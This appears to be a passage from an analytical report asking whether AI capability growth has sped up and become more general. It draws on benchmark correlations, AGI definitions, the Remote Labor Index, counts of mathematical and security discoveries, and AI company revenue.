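Epoch AI also measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that correlations will be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of model release dates, because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

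Six invented models show how strong this effect can be.

| Release year | Model | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | B | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | D | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | E | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | F | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at maths. Yet across all six models, the rank correlation between the two skills is 0.83, and a single component explains 96 percent of the variance. That component reflects only the passage of time, during which developers improved both skills.

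Differences in model size also produce high correlations between abilities, because a developer's largest model usually beats its smallest at nearly everything. Scale is then a common cause of many abilities, but they can still be distinct, just as height and strength are distinct even though good nutrition increases both in children.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

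If benchmark scores rise together because they reflect a deep general ability, a faster rise on coding benchmarks would be a good sign of faster progress elsewhere. If they rise together only because developers choose to train many skills at once, the index might have steepened because developers paid for more kinds of training, and the new pace would last only as long as they could keep paying.

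Comparing models of similar size from the same few months would remove much of the distortion. A developer could get even better evidence from an experiment, by training one copy of a model on a single skill, leaving another copy alone, and comparing the two on other skills.

### Definitions with a human standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, weighted equally, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

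On this scale, improving one skill can add only a limited number of points, since even superhuman maths earns at most 10 out of 100. The ECI has no maximum, so progress on ever harder maths and coding benchmarks can keep raising it. A steeper ECI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are approaching this standard faster, because progress towards it now depends mostly on their weakest abilities.

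The standard is open to several objections. It weights the ten abilities equally, but nothing shows that auditory processing matters as much as reasoning. An average can also hide a crippling weakness, as the paper acknowledges. A model that scored 90 percent but could not store long-term memories would be of little use in many jobs. The ten abilities come from studies of people, and AI models' abilities may divide differently. Epoch AI's second component, for example, does not match any of the ten. Someone interested in AI's economic effects might prefer to test models on paid work.

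Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition closer to work, under which an AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged that it "almost" met this definition, with important gaps that are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

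Both definitions are about the level a model has reached. A steeper slope may bring forward the date when a model meets them, but only if the abilities it still lacks are among those improving faster.

### What evidence of breadth would look like

The most direct evidence would be faster progress on tasks that developers had not trained for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether its scores follow the general component, but outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. Results so far are mixed. The trend on WeirdML's unusual coding problems remained linear through 2024. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic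 difficulty. Developers seem unlikely to prioritize one video game in training, though they may well train on games in general.

Hidden tests are easier to arrange. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. This comes close to testing general intelligence in the sense of learning a new skill from little experience. However, developers can build similar games for training without having seen the ones in the test, so the score is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. It is also no evidence about slope, because testers would have to give several generations of models the same hidden tasks and compare the trend with the index.

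Messy work is a harder test, because a worker has to find the relevant information and decide what a good result would be. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 percent. So the model with a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 missed about a third of what Epoch AI looks for in its staff's work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

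Software shows a similar gap. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. These results concern levels of performance, and a constant gap would not affect the slope.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects and measures how often human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the projects took freelancers 29 hours on average. The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026, when Anthropic published its results for Claude Fable 5.2.

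That is a large rise, but whether it sped up is unclear. The table shows the pace in percentage points and in log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), the scale the ECI's formula uses for capability.

| Best result | Score | Projects | Points per month since previous | Log-odds per month since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, at launch | 2.5% | 6 | | |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
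| June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 2.9 | 0.37 |
| November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 5.1 | 0.26 |

Whether the pace increased from the third period to the one in the fourth row depends on the scale. In percentage points, the pace between June and November was almost twice that of the preceding months, but in log-odds it was more than a quarter slower. The slow start is also uncertain, because it rests on a difference of four projects.

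The test conditions also changed. Brand and Burnham note that the first models had only an hour per project and little useful software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later set-up with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. Better conditions probably account for some of the rise, but not most of it, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the testers extended the time limit and added software. In the June results, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, although it also had a larger budget.

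The index is a useful test of breadth because it covers work such as animation, architecture and product design, where a computer cannot easily check the result. Progress there is harder to explain by training on maths and code. The scores also agree with the ECI in at least one case. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the top of the ECI in October, both completed about 21 percent of the projects.

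Still, the projects lean towards multimedia, and each comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files. Results depend heavily on the kind of work. In February 2026, the best score was 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, 30 percent on a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, and 74 percent on tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. (The last figure includes ties with human professionals.)

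In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as the time a human needed rose, so the assumption behind time horizons fails on this mix of work. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge and people both gave those models a success rate of about 3 percent, but for the newer Opus 4.8, the judge gave 18.8 percent and people gave 8.3 percent. A trend based on the judge would have been far too steep, because its error grew with newer models.

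### Discoveries

In METR's August 2026 research note *Q*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in public records of discoveries. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in optimisation.

The OpenSSL encryption project disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. Microsoft was on course to disclose about 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025, though only 1.3 percent of its 2026 entries are credited to AI. The increase was generally smaller for more serious vulnerabilities. One database recorded 45 percent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can take months or years to appear in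 such records, however.

By contrast, none of seven optimisation series showed a clear change in slope. Software improvements to the chess engine Stockfish, for instance, have added about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace in 2026.

If one general ability had improved, we might expect the rate of discovery to rise in all three fields. The uneven results are some evidence against a general improvement, but METR lists other explanations. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on other problems, and AI companies may keep their own algorithmic discoveries secret. The study therefore shows a faster rate of discovery in one field but does not settle whether general ability improved.

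#### Mathematics since August

The evidence for mathematics became much stronger in the autumn. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The annualised rate is more than 60 times the earlier average. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November.

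The rate of discovery is very high and has clearly increased, but the models' ability may not have sped up nearly as much. Suppose 100 problems all require a capability between 165 and 175 on some index. Frontier models that improve by a steady 15 points a year would solve none of them for years and then all of them within eight months.

The number of solutions also depends on how many problems people give the models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 October results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 percent. Each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a company could pose twice as many problems of similar difficulty and get about twice as many solutions from the same model.

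Older counts are an unreliable baseline for the less famous problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. djbinder's count of famous problems is less affected, because people notice when somebody solves one.

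OpenAI's results cover most of the main areas of mathematics. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many cases, and the rest are general proofs. But mathematics has checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence about a model's skill at managing a project or judging a design.

### Company revenue

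Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is hard to game. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose two companies start with revenues of 10 and 1 and grow threefold and tenfold a year. Over three years, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so it grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold.

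Todd wrote in the spring that the test would be whether Anthropic kept up its pace once it could no longer gain by catching up with OpenAI. Later figures for OpenAI show that revenue follows capability only loosely. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, even though it had released a stronger model in between. OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly.

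Revenue is good evidence that AI has become valuable to many customers. The industry's revenue growth accelerated up to early 2026, but this does not show that ability grew faster, since prices, marketing and chip supply also affect sales. Revenue is also a poor test of generality, because a company could earn as much from one very useful skill, such as coding, as from a hundred moderately useful ones.
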